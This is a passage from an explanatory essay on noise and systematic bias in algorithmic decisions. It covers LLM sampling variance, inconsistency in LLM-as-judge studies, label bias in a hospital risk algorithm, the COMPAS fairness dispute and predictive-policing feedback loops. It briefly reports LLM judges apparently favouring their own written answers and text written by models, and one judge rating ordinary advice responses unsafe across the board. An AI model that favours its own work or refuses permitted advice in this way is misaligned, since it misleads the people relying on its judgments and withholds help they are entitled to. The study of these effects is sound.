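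Disagreement tends to fall as accuracy rises. On the breast ultrasounds, a larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than a smaller one, and the share of patients on whom all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, stability hardly changed. Lockfisch and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that two independently trained models should disagree about as often as a single model is wrong, if their combined probabilities are well calibrated. The Catalan models disagreed 9% of the time but were wrong about a third of the time, which is another sign that they share their errors. Comparing models can flag doubtful cases for a doctor to review, but it cannot identify the patients in the imaging study whom every model misdiagnosed.

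A hospital normally installs one model, which will give a patient the same diagnosis on Tuesday as on Monday. The patient may still object that the diagnosis depended on a random seed, and an arbitrary choice may matter more when one model decides every case. This arbitrariness is not noise within that hospital, but it becomes noise if the hospital uses several models or replaces its model, or if patients could go to any of several hospitals with different models.

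### Updates

Sibony's condition for consistency was that the algorithm doesn't change, but models often do. Retraining a model on newer data can change its predictions for people whose circumstances are the same. Ganesh and colleagues point out that this can invalidate advice given to an applicant. Suppose someone is refused a loan and pays off a debt because the model would have approved them without it. The new model may still refuse them.

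Unlike a judge's bad mood, an update to an algorithm lasts and affects everyone at once. Identical applicants assessed before and after the update may be treated differently, but a noise audit on any single day wouldn't detect this. An organisation can measure the effect by running a fixed set of old cases through both versions. To do so, it has to know that an update has happened, and companies that sell access to language models don't always announce them.

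### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, a process called sampling. Users can often adjust the sampling with a setting called temperature, T, which makes the probability of a token proportional to e^(score/T).

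Suppose the model must answer "A" or "B", and the score for "A" is one point higher. At a temperature of 2 it answers "A" 62% of the time, at 1 it does so 73% of the time, and at 0.5, 88%. At zero it always answers "A", because it always takes the token with the highest score. So temperature matters much more when the scores are close than when one answer is far ahead.

A large language model's answers can still differ when its temperature is set to zero. *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026), a research paper published by HEC Paris, lists three causes besides sampling: silent updates, numerical rounding and expert routing.

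Because computers round their results, they can get different totals by adding the same numbers in a different order. If a computer rounded everything to whole numbers, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would give 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, which rounds to 1, for a total of 1,001. Real computers keep many more digits, so the difference is tiny, but the order of the additions may depend on how many users' requests the server is handling together. The difference changes which token the model picks only when two are almost tied, but the rest of the answer may then diverge. In expert routing, a model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, known as experts, and small differences can change which ones.

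Coqueret and colleagues conclude that researchers generally cannot reproduce results exactly when they use a company's model over the internet. Researchers have more control when they run a downloadable model on their own machines, but the results still depend on the hardware and software. Coqueret and colleagues recommend treating an output as a draw from a distribution rather than a fixed measurement. Step 3 is therefore false, as usually stated, for this kind of algorithm.

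### Fifty runs of the same question

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much the verdicts of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, varied between runs. The models decided which of two answers to a question was better, or called a tie. The 29 questions covered subjects such as coding, ethics and writing, and each model judged each pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1, the default. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the model's most common verdict on a question.

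| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate at temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate at temperature 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate at temperature 1 | 46% | 56% |
| Average flip rate at temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

On average, a run agreed with the model's usual verdict 86% of the time at temperature 1 and 95% of the time at zero. Two runs agree with each other less often. For example, on a question with a flip rate of 20% and no ties, two runs have a 32% chance of disagreeing (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

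The flip rate averaged 2.9% on the easier questions, about half of the total, and 23.6% on the harder ones. Verdicts were stable on knowledge and role-play questions but not on coding, writing and reasoning questions. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, so the test was meant to be hard. When the models scored each answer separately out of ten, the two answers differed by only 0.19 points on average for one model and 0.36 for the other. When two answers are nearly equal, a flipped verdict may do little harm, since either choice is defensible.

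Other evidence suggests higher consistency, at least on questions with a clear answer. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 of Posner and Saran's runs on the car accident case. Both of Yagubyan's models are also well behind current ones, so the 86% is better read as a warning about close calls than as an estimate for today's language models.

### Wording, order and format

A language model, like a human judge, may react to details that should make no difference. Yagubyan rewrote the instructions for ten questions without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 comparisons. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each verdict was based on 20 runs and borderline questions were the most likely to change.

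Typing errors in the material can also change a verdict. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, gave four models 3,822 passages answering questions such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina. The models had to decide whether each passage picked one of the two people or stayed neutral. When the researchers introduced typos, informal spelling or missing punctuation at a realistic level and asked again, verdicts changed in 1.7% to 2.1% of cases for GPT-5.4, 0.7% to 1.8% for Gemma-4-12B, and 4.3% to 12.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

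Typos changed verdicts from neutral to picking a side up to 120 times as often as they did the reverse. Ryu and colleagues suspect that a model needs the whole passage to classify it as neutral, while a single surviving fragment can make the passage appear to take a side. The scattered typos produced a statistical bias, although the imbalance shrank towards zero in the more robust models.

The form of the question can also change the answer. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced the internal connections that produced the judgments in five models, and found a shared part that evaluates the material and separate parts near the output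 that turn the evaluation into a rating or a yes/no answer. Much of the inconsistency came from the output parts, so the underlying evaluation may be steadier than the answers. Kahneman and colleagues describe a similar fault in people, who can agree about a case and still use a rating scale differently.

### Disagreement between models

In Yagubyan's study, the two models' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of 29 questions, or 76%. Taking the majority of 50 runs removes most of the run-to-run variation, so the disagreement on the other seven questions comes mostly from lasting differences between the models.

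In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared how six models (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemma-3-27B, Claude-Haiku-4.5, Command-A, GPT-4o-Mini and Llama-3.3-70B) rated responses to about 350 requests on criteria such as safety and helpfulness. Some requests were openly harmful, and others asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The models' ratings were closer on the harmful requests. On the advice requests, Claude-Haiku-4.5 rated most responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other models were more lenient.

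The study also translated the requests and responses into five languages and checked whether each model's verdict stayed the same. Command-A's verdicts on whether the advice was safe matched 98.7% of the time. But their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.09. Command-A called nearly everything safe, so its verdicts would have matched almost as often by chance. Claude-Haiku-4.5's verdicts matched only 80% of the time but had an alpha of 0.58, because it used both verdicts. A model can therefore be highly consistent while hardly distinguishing between cases, like the rule that gives every offender 7 years. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the machine translation rather than the models.

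### Models and people on the same cases

Few studies have put people and language models through the same test of consistency. NTU's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises one by Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, which gave both groups decisions involving risk, probability and trade-offs. The models were far less noisy than the people and usually repeated their decisions when the scenario was identical, but they often reacted more sharply than people to minor changes in it. The results support step 3 for identical inputs. In practice, though, two cases that deserve the same treatment rarely arrive in the same words, so a model may still decide them differently.

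Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*. They asked 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to decide whether people in invented case studies needed long-term care. Each expert judged ten cases. Each model judged two versions of the ten cases, three times each. The researchers used the default temperature because they reasoned that a settled opinion should stay the same despite some randomness.

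| | Average number granted support | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 3.57 | 2.68 |
| Physicians | 3.67 | 2.00 |
| Psychologists | 5.35 | 2.21 |

The standard deviations measure something close to level noise, and the models' is the largest of the three. With so few participants, it is safest to conclude that the models varied about as much as the experts did. The models' standard deviation combines differences between the seven models with differences between runs of the same model.

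The two studies are compatible if a single model is more consistent than a single person but different models differ about as much as different experts do. Yagubyan's results fit this pattern. If the pattern holds, an organisation that replaced fifty underwriters with one language model would remove most of its noise, but one that let each department pick its own model might keep much of it.

### Which kind of noise it is

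The three kinds of noise that Kahneman and colleagues distinguish in people have rough counterparts in algorithms:

| Source of variation | Closest human counterpart | Where the comparison strains |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling and rounding | Occasion noise | Runs are separate draws, while a person's mood can affect a whole day's cases |
| An update | Occasion noise | The change lasts and affects every case |
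| Wording, order and format | Occasion or pattern noise | The reaction can repeat exactly whenever the wording does |
| Different seeds or training samples | Pattern noise | Only one of the possible models may ever be in use |
| Different models | Level and pattern noise | An organisation chooses its model, while defendants get a judge by chance |

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one judge. Yagubyan argues that the judge is the model together with its instructions, so rewording the instructions replaces the judge. A company that thinks of its model as the judge will see the same change as occasion noise. For an applicant, the important thing is whether the instructions vary between applicants. If the company uses the same instructions for everybody, their effect is a bias or a shared case error, but if each recruiter writes new ones, the effect is noise. A model that responds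 to an applicant's own phrasing in the same way every time is perfectly consistent, but it may still treat two equally good candidates differently because they phrase things differently.

### Averaging repeated runs

The random part of a model's variation has a simple remedy, which is to run the model several times and average the results. Suppose that a model scores essays out of ten. Its bias is its average error over all possible runs, and averaging n runs leaves that unchanged. If the runs are independent, the squared noise of their sum is n times the squared noise of one run. Dividing the sum by n divides its squared noise by n², which leaves:

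mean squared error = bias² + noise²/n

In Yagubyan's study, the squared noise of a single score out of ten was 0.36. Suppose the model also scores every essay half a point too high, so that its squared bias is 0.25. One run then has a mean squared error of 0.61. Averaging four runs reduces this to 0.34, nine runs to 0.29, and 36 runs to 0.26, but no number of runs can reduce it below 0.25.

When a model chooses between two options, taking a majority vote over several runs can strengthen its bias. Suppose that two answers are equally good, and that a model picks the one listed first 60% of the time. With a majority vote over 11 runs, the first answer wins 75% of the time, and with 51 runs, 93%. The same thing happened in the bail example, where removing the noise turned a majority into unanimity. If the better answer is listed second, the extra runs can make the wrong verdict nearly certain.

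Yagubyan found that a majority vote over 11 runs matched the verdict from all 50 runs 95% of the time on average. Yagubyan calls the remaining mismatches incorrect outcomes, but they are compared with the model's usual verdict, which may itself be wrong.

Users can cancel out a preference for the first option by swapping the order in half of the runs. Other biases are harder to identify. GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for whatever comes first. But Yagubyan also reports that the order changed at random between runs, which should have cancelled a pure order effect. GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A itself, and Yagubyan admits that it may have been favouring its own work. If so, swapping the order would not help, and fifty runs would reproduce the favouritism more reliably than one.

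## How data, design and outputs carry systematic error

The model that copied the New York bail judges removed their noise but kept their shared mistakes. The case for algorithms therefore depends heavily on step 5, that the algorithm's bias is no worse than people's or that someone can find and correct it. Each of these claims is sometimes true, depending on what the model learns to predict, how people produced the data, and whether anyone has a second measure to check against.

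### Why training removes noise and keeps bias

A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, such as the premium an underwriter set. It has three parts:

label = truth + b(x) + random error

A model trained on human judgments to minimise squared error learns to predict the average judgment for cases with the same recorded facts. Random errors largely cancel when many judgments are averaged, but the average error people make in those cases remains. The model therefore learns the correct answer plus that error.

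For example, suppose that an insurer's adjusters estimate the cost of repairing cars after a common kind of crash, and that the true cost is always $2,000. Their estimates are right on average for city claims but $200 too low for rural ones, with noise of $300 in both places. The insurer then trains a model on these estimates. For rural claims, the results are:

| Who estimates a rural claim | Bias | Random error | Mean squared error |
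|---|---|---|---|
| One adjuster | −$200 | $300 | 130,000 |
| Model trained on 9 past rural claims | −$200 | $100 | 50,000 |
| Model trained on 900 | −$200 | $10 | 40,100 |
| Model trained on 90,000 | −$200 | $1 | 40,001 |

The model is far more accurate than an adjuster, but its training labels are $200 too low, so no amount of data will bring its squared error below 40,000. Developers usually test a model on past cases they kept out of training. That test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the labels of those cases are also $200 too low and the model's average error would appear to be about zero.

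Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, prove a general version of this for linear regression, the standard way of fitting a weighted formula. If the errors in the labels are unrelated to the inputs and to the true outcome, the fitted weights are right on average. If the errors are related to the inputs, the weights are generally wrong, which adds to the formula's squared error an amount that more data doesn't remove.

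The model can only learn a bias that correlates with something in its data. If half the crashes were rural but the insurer's records didn't show where crashes happened, the model would estimate $1,900 for every claim. That would halve the average squared error, from 20,000 to 10,000, even though the model would have less information.

### Samples, records and proxy labels

A model trained on accurate labels can still make systematic errors if its sample is unrepresentative. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial face classifiers misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and up to 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The developers had built their training sets from the faces that were easiest to find. An overall accuracy figure can hide this gap. If darker-skinned women made up 5% of a test set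 and had a 34.7% error rate, while everyone else had a 0.8% error rate, the overall error would be only about 2.5%.

Data can also accurately record past discrimination. Amazon trained an experimental hiring tool on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and the tool learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's". The company abandoned the tool. Training it on more résumés from the same pool would not have removed this bias.

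Often nobody has recorded the outcome that matters, so developers use a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for it, such as arrests for crime or a doctor's diagnosis for illness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods and that patients with worse access to care often go undiagnosed. Both proxies therefore miss more cases in some groups than in others.

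*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts diabetes risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. The model was trained on doctors' diagnoses. Blood tests showed that it underestimated the risk in every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race or ethnicity as an input did not fix this, because doctors had missed some cases of diabetes.

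Mikhaeil and colleagues try to correct such labels by modelling how they arise. In their diabetes example, they assume that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them. They then adjust the predictions using public health research on how common diabetes is. This improves accuracy and equity, but it requires knowledge from outside the training data. Where that knowledge is limited, they recommend testing how much the predictions change under different assumptions.

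### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-documented example of a proxy label comes from American hospitals, which run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Science, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that helps choose patients for these programmes. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

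One study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for a programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

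The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost the following year without using race. It relied on insurance claims, which covered age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs. Its predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were.

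All of these patients had insurance, so something else must have caused the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, work and child care. They also point to distrust of the health system and to how doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

A simulation measured the effect on the programme by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

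Next they trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model placed at highest risk.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
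| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models did reasonably well on every outcome, and a developer could have defended any of the labels. But the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study that measured bias differently, also found a racial gap among high-risk patients when the label was cost, but none when it was chronic conditions. Gaps remained among lower-risk patients.

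The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then changed only the label, to an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence for the second half of step 5, because people found the bias and largely corrected it without a new statistical method.

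Removing inputs can also help when the label can't be changed. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the same kind of data to train two models to predict cost, one with every available input and one with only patients' current health. The simpler model was better, and fairer, at finding the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. Past spending and demographics improve predictions of cost partly by showing who gets less care, much as the location of the crash did in the insurance example.

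### Choices in the design

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2019) separates two algorithms that people tend to confuse. The "screener" scores each applicant, and the "trainer" builds the screener from data. Designers choose the trainer's cases, its candidate inputs and the outcome it should predict. For instance, a police department that trains on past officers' arrest counts will rank highly the recruits who are likely to make many arrests, but it will hire different people if it trains on officers' rapport with the community.

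Deleting a group variable such as race is a common safeguard, but it often does little. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that race in the United States is correlated with neighbourhood and high school, so a model that isn't given race may use these as proxies. The hospital algorithm had no race variable and still produced a large racial gap.

Including group membership as an input to a model can reduce discrimination. Suppose that teachers' recommendation letters rate one group of college applicants 5 points too low, and that college grades are accurate. A model with this input can learn that a letter worth 70 points from this group predicts the same grades as a letter worth 75 from another. Without it, the model must treat equal letter scores alike. This correction works only if the label is accurate, which is why including race didn't fix the diabetes model. It may also conflict with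 laws against considering race.

A single formula can fail because the same fact means different things in different groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar whose link with diabetes complications varies with ancestry. Farming advice calibrated on the irrigated plains of Punjab is wrong for Vidarbha, an Indian region that relies on rain. A formula fitted to pooled data is a compromise, usually closest to what suits the group that supplied the most cases.

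### Amplification beyond the data

A model can be more biased than the decisions it learned from. If recruiters rejected 60% of past applicants with a given profile, a model that always gives the likelier answer will reject every applicant with that profile. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs has a similar effect.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, measured amplification in the marking of science tests. They used five questions from a California test for eighth-graders, each with about 200,000 short answers that human markers had scored 0, 1 or 2. Students still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers. For each question, the researchers trained a language model, BERT, to predict the human scores, then compared how often the markers and the model gave each group the top score.

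The markers gave English learners the top score less often, and the model widened that gap on all five questions. The increase ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the original gap. Averaged over ten training runs, the increase was statistically significant on every question.

Wang and colleagues trace the increase to the rarity of top-scoring answers from English learners, which typically make up less than 1% of the data. Every answer counts equally in training, so these few hardly affect what the model learns. They argue that the model treats the phrasing of fluent students as a sign of scientific knowledge. Researchers call this a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the test is meant to measure. In support, they found that a model could often tell the two groups' answers apart even when the human scores were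 the same.

They then added 20 artificial answers per question, in which GPT-4o rewrote strong answers in the style of English learners. This cut the increase from 1.4 points to 0.5 on one question and eliminated it on another, but on a third it rose slightly, from 1.6 to 1.7. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The measured effect is modest and comes from an old, small model trained on about 1,400 answers per question, so larger systems may show less of it. The measurement also treats the human scores as correct. If the markers were already unfair to English learners, the model's unfairness would add to theirs.

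A model's architecture can also amplify bias. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained image generators on photographs of celebrities, 58% of them women. A small model generated women in roughly the same proportion, while deeper models exceeded it. Adding parameters without adding depth did not have this effect.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that large language models typically exaggerate the biases of the people whose text they learned from, and that many of these biases grow with each generation of models. It also cites the models' preference for text written by language models over text written by people. This preference is unlikely to come from the training data, so cleaner data would not be enough to remove bias. The growth across generations is not universal, however, since Ryu and colleagues found that typing errors biased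 the more robust models least.

### Cut-offs, rankings and readers

When people act on a score, a strict cut-off can turn a small bias into a large difference in treatment. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but a model scores one of them 0.2 standard deviations too low. If the scores follow bell curves and the cut-off is the other group's median, 50% of that group and 42% of the underscored group qualify. If the cut-off admits only the top 3% of the other group, 1.9% of the underscored group qualify, a rate more than a third lower.

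People who use the scores may not correct the bias in them. In the hospital study, doctors saw patients' records as well as their scores, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%, so the doctors undid only a small part of the bias. A doctor could easily mistake a high "risk" score for a measure of illness when it was a forecast of spending.

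A model's bias can also depend on the settings used to run it. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that changing how a trained image generator samples its pictures can increase or reduce its bias. An organisation that audited such a model and later changed these settings would no longer know how biased its outputs were.

### The COMPAS dispute

Step 5 also works only if people can agree on whether an algorithm is biased. COMPAS, the commercial risk score that did little better than online volunteers, became the standard example of how hard it is to agree. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had received a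 low score.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a score meant about the same for both groups. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants reoffended. Both sides had correct figures but used different measures of fairness. The two measures conflict because 51% of Black defendants reoffended overall, compared with 39% of White defendants.

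Suppose that in each of two groups, 70% of people flagged as high-risk reoffend and 20% of the others do. The score is then equally well calibrated, meaning that it implies the same risk in both groups.

| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 60 | 20 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 42 (70% of flagged) | 14 (70% of flagged) |
| Not flagged and reoffend | 8 (20% of unflagged) | 16 (20% of unflagged) |
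| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
| Reoffenders missed | 8 of 50 (16%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

More people in Group A reoffend, so a calibrated score must flag more of its members, and some of those flags will be wrong. To see that this holds generally, let p be the share of a group who reoffend, F the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged and M the share of reoffenders missed. Among flagged people, the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders is:

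p(1 − M) / ((1 − p)F)

Equal calibration requires this ratio to be the same in both groups. If the false positive rate F and the miss rate M are also the same, then p/(1 − p) must be the same, so the groups must reoffend at the same rate. If they reoffend at different rates, all three conditions can hold only if F is zero, so that no flag is wrong. The same reasoning about unflagged people then requires M to be zero too, so prediction must be perfect. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version of this for scores with any number of levels.

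The result applies to human judges as much as to algorithms, so it isn't an argument against replacing judges with algorithms. But deciding whether an algorithm discriminates less than judges do requires choosing a measure. Equal calibration is reasonable if the main concern is that a score should mean the same thing for everybody, and equal error rates are reasonable if the main concern is that innocent people should face the same risk of being misclassified. Rearrest is also only a proxy for reoffending, so a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate the risk from Black defendants if police arrest them more often for the same conduct.

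### When biased decisions produce a less biased model

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, challenges the saying "bias in, bias out" by arguing that noise in past decisions can help a model unlearn the bias in them. If a prejudiced recruiter never interviews a certain kind of applicant, the data contain no evidence that the recruiter is wrong. But if the recruiter is sometimes in an unusually good mood, or has colleagues with different tastes, a few of those applicants get interviews, which work like an accidental experiment.

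In Cowgill's model, a recruiter chooses between two types of applicant for each interview. For example, the stronger type might pass 60% of interviews and the weaker type 30%, while the recruiter is biased towards the weaker type. The training data show which applicants got an offer, with those who were never interviewed counted as failures. An algorithm trained on these data always picks the type with the higher recorded success rate.

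| How often the recruiter picks the stronger type | Recruiter's pass rate | Recorded success, stronger type | Recorded success, weaker type | Algorithm's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 36% | 12% | 24% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 42% | 24% | 18% | 60% |

If the recruiter's choices contain no noise, the algorithm copies them. With a little noise, it does worse than the recruiter, because it drops the recruiter's occasional choices of the stronger type without learning from them. Once the recruiter picks the stronger type more than a third of the time, the algorithm always picks it. The noise needed to reach this point falls as the gap between the types grows, so a model can correct the most harmful prejudices most easily. But even when the recruiter picks the stronger type 40% of the time, the data understate its advantage, giving a ratio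 of 24 to 18 rather than 60 to 30. Cowgill shows that removing this bias entirely would require recruiters who chose at random.

This gives noise a value that the error equation leaves out. Where people are consistent, a model that fits the data closely may only have copied their judgments, which is awkward for developers, who usually prefer data that allows a close fit. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, adds that experts' labels may be poor training data if the experts are too consistent, and advises regulators to look for settings with high bias and low noise.

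Cowgill ran an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. An algorithm had learned from four years of applications to predict which candidates would receive offers. It scored about 40,000 new applications and selected about 800 with at least a 10% estimated chance of an offer. A random half of these candidates got an interview automatically, while the rest went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

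Candidates whom only the algorithm would have picked were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those whom both the algorithm and the recruiters picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept, and more productive once hired. They were more likely to be women or members of racial minorities, to have graduated from non-elite colleges, or to lack a referral. The gains came mainly from types of candidate that recruiters had rarely chosen but had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts.

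This is good evidence, because the interviews were random and blind, though it covers only one job at one company. The theory assumes that the noise is random and that interviewers grade fairly. If they mark down candidates of the disadvantaged type severely enough, no amount of noise in choosing candidates will correct the algorithm.

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that a model can even reverse a bias. Suppose that half of the pedestrians in each racial group behave suspiciously, and that 40% of these carry contraband, against 10% of the rest. The true rate is therefore 25% in both groups. Officers see the behaviour, but the data don't record it. They search only suspicious White pedestrians, but are so biased that they search every Black one. What a model learns from their records depends on its label:

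| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, learning only from people searched | 40% | 25% |
| Whether officers will search | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband found, counting people not searched as having none | 20% | 25% |

A model trained only on searches rates White pedestrians as riskier, because the officers searched White pedestrians only when they seemed suspicious. The other two labels make Black pedestrians look riskier. Rambachan and Roth confirmed the pattern by varying the officers' bias in simulations with New York City police records from 2008 to 2013. Similarly, if managers hire only exceptional Black applicants, the Black employees in the data will look better than Black applicants in general.

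This effect depends on selective labels, which also complicated the bail study, and on officers using relevant information that the data lack. It also depends on officers recording contraband honestly. If they plant or overlook it, the label itself is biased. The reversed model is also inaccurate, since it overestimates the risk from White pedestrians.

The company Cowgill studied counted applicants who were not interviewed as failures, and this is the kind of label that inherits bias in Rambachan and Roth's analysis. The two results are compatible because more prejudice in the data makes such a model harsher on the disadvantaged group, but the model can still treat that group better than the recruiters did if their decisions were noisy enough.

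### Whether a model's bias is easier to find

Kleinberg and colleagues make the most careful case for the second half of step 5. Managers accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why they chose as they did, and nobody can rerun their decision with the applicant's sex changed. An investigator can change one input to an algorithm and see whether the answer changes, inspect the training data, and ask why the designers chose to predict a particular outcome. These checks are possible even if nobody can understand the model by reading its code.

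They add that the law would have to require companies to keep the training data, the trainer and the screener, and to let investigators use them. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Systems that retrain continuously, such as those that place online advertisements, may leave no copy of the version that made a particular decision. Obermeyer and colleagues also note that commercial algorithms are typically proprietary, and that their own access to one was unusual.

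Access to a model does not always reveal whether it is biased. Changing an applicant's race does not affect the output of a model that has no race variable, though the model may rely on neighbourhood instead. Reading the weights can also mislead. Cowgill shows that an algorithm with a negative weight on inexperience can help inexperienced applicants if recruiters penalised inexperience more heavily. Judging whether an algorithm is an improvement requires comparing its decisions with the ones people would have made.

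The hardest case is a biased label. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) argues that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because the bias is a mismatch between what the data record and what the designers wanted to know. The hospital algorithm passed every check against cost, and the researchers found the problem only because they could link its scores to diagnoses and laboratory tests.

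## How decisions feed back and reinforce a bias

Many organisations have only the records their own decisions produce, with no independent check like the hospital's laboratory tests. A bank that refuses everyone from one village never sees any of them repay a loan, so its records give it no reason to start lending to them.

In a feedback loop like this, a decision determines what people observe, the observations become data, and the data shape the next decision. A loop can bias even a model that began with perfect data. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group argues in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that even representative crime data become unrepresentative once an algorithm directs the patrols. The hospital algorithm's bias came instead from its designers' choice of cost as the label, and it would have persisted without any retraining.

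### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols happened to record 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B. The police send out ten patrols a day. Each patrol records one crime a day wherever it goes, and nobody records crime where no patrol goes. The table gives the crimes on record in A and B under three rules, with A's share of the total in brackets.

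| Rule | Start | After 10 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every patrol goes to the district with the higher count | 60 and 40 (60%) | 160 and 40 (80%) | 1,060 and 40 (96%) |
| Patrols go in proportion to the counts | 60 and 40 (60%) | 120 and 80 (60%) | 660 and 440 (60%) |
| Patrols go in proportion to counts corrected for patrol presence | 60 and 40 (60%) | 160 and 140 (53%) | 1,060 and 1,040 (50%) |

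Under the first rule, B's count never changes, and the same would be true if A had started only one crime ahead. Under the second rule, six patrols record six crimes in A and four record four in B, so the new data appear to confirm the old split. The bias doesn't grow, but more data doesn't remove it.

The correction divides each district's new crimes by its share of the patrols. A's six crimes become 6/0.6 = 10 and B's four become 4/0.4 = 10, so both counts grow equally and the old difference matters less every day. The correction doesn't work with the first rule, which sends no patrols to B, so no crimes are recorded there to correct.

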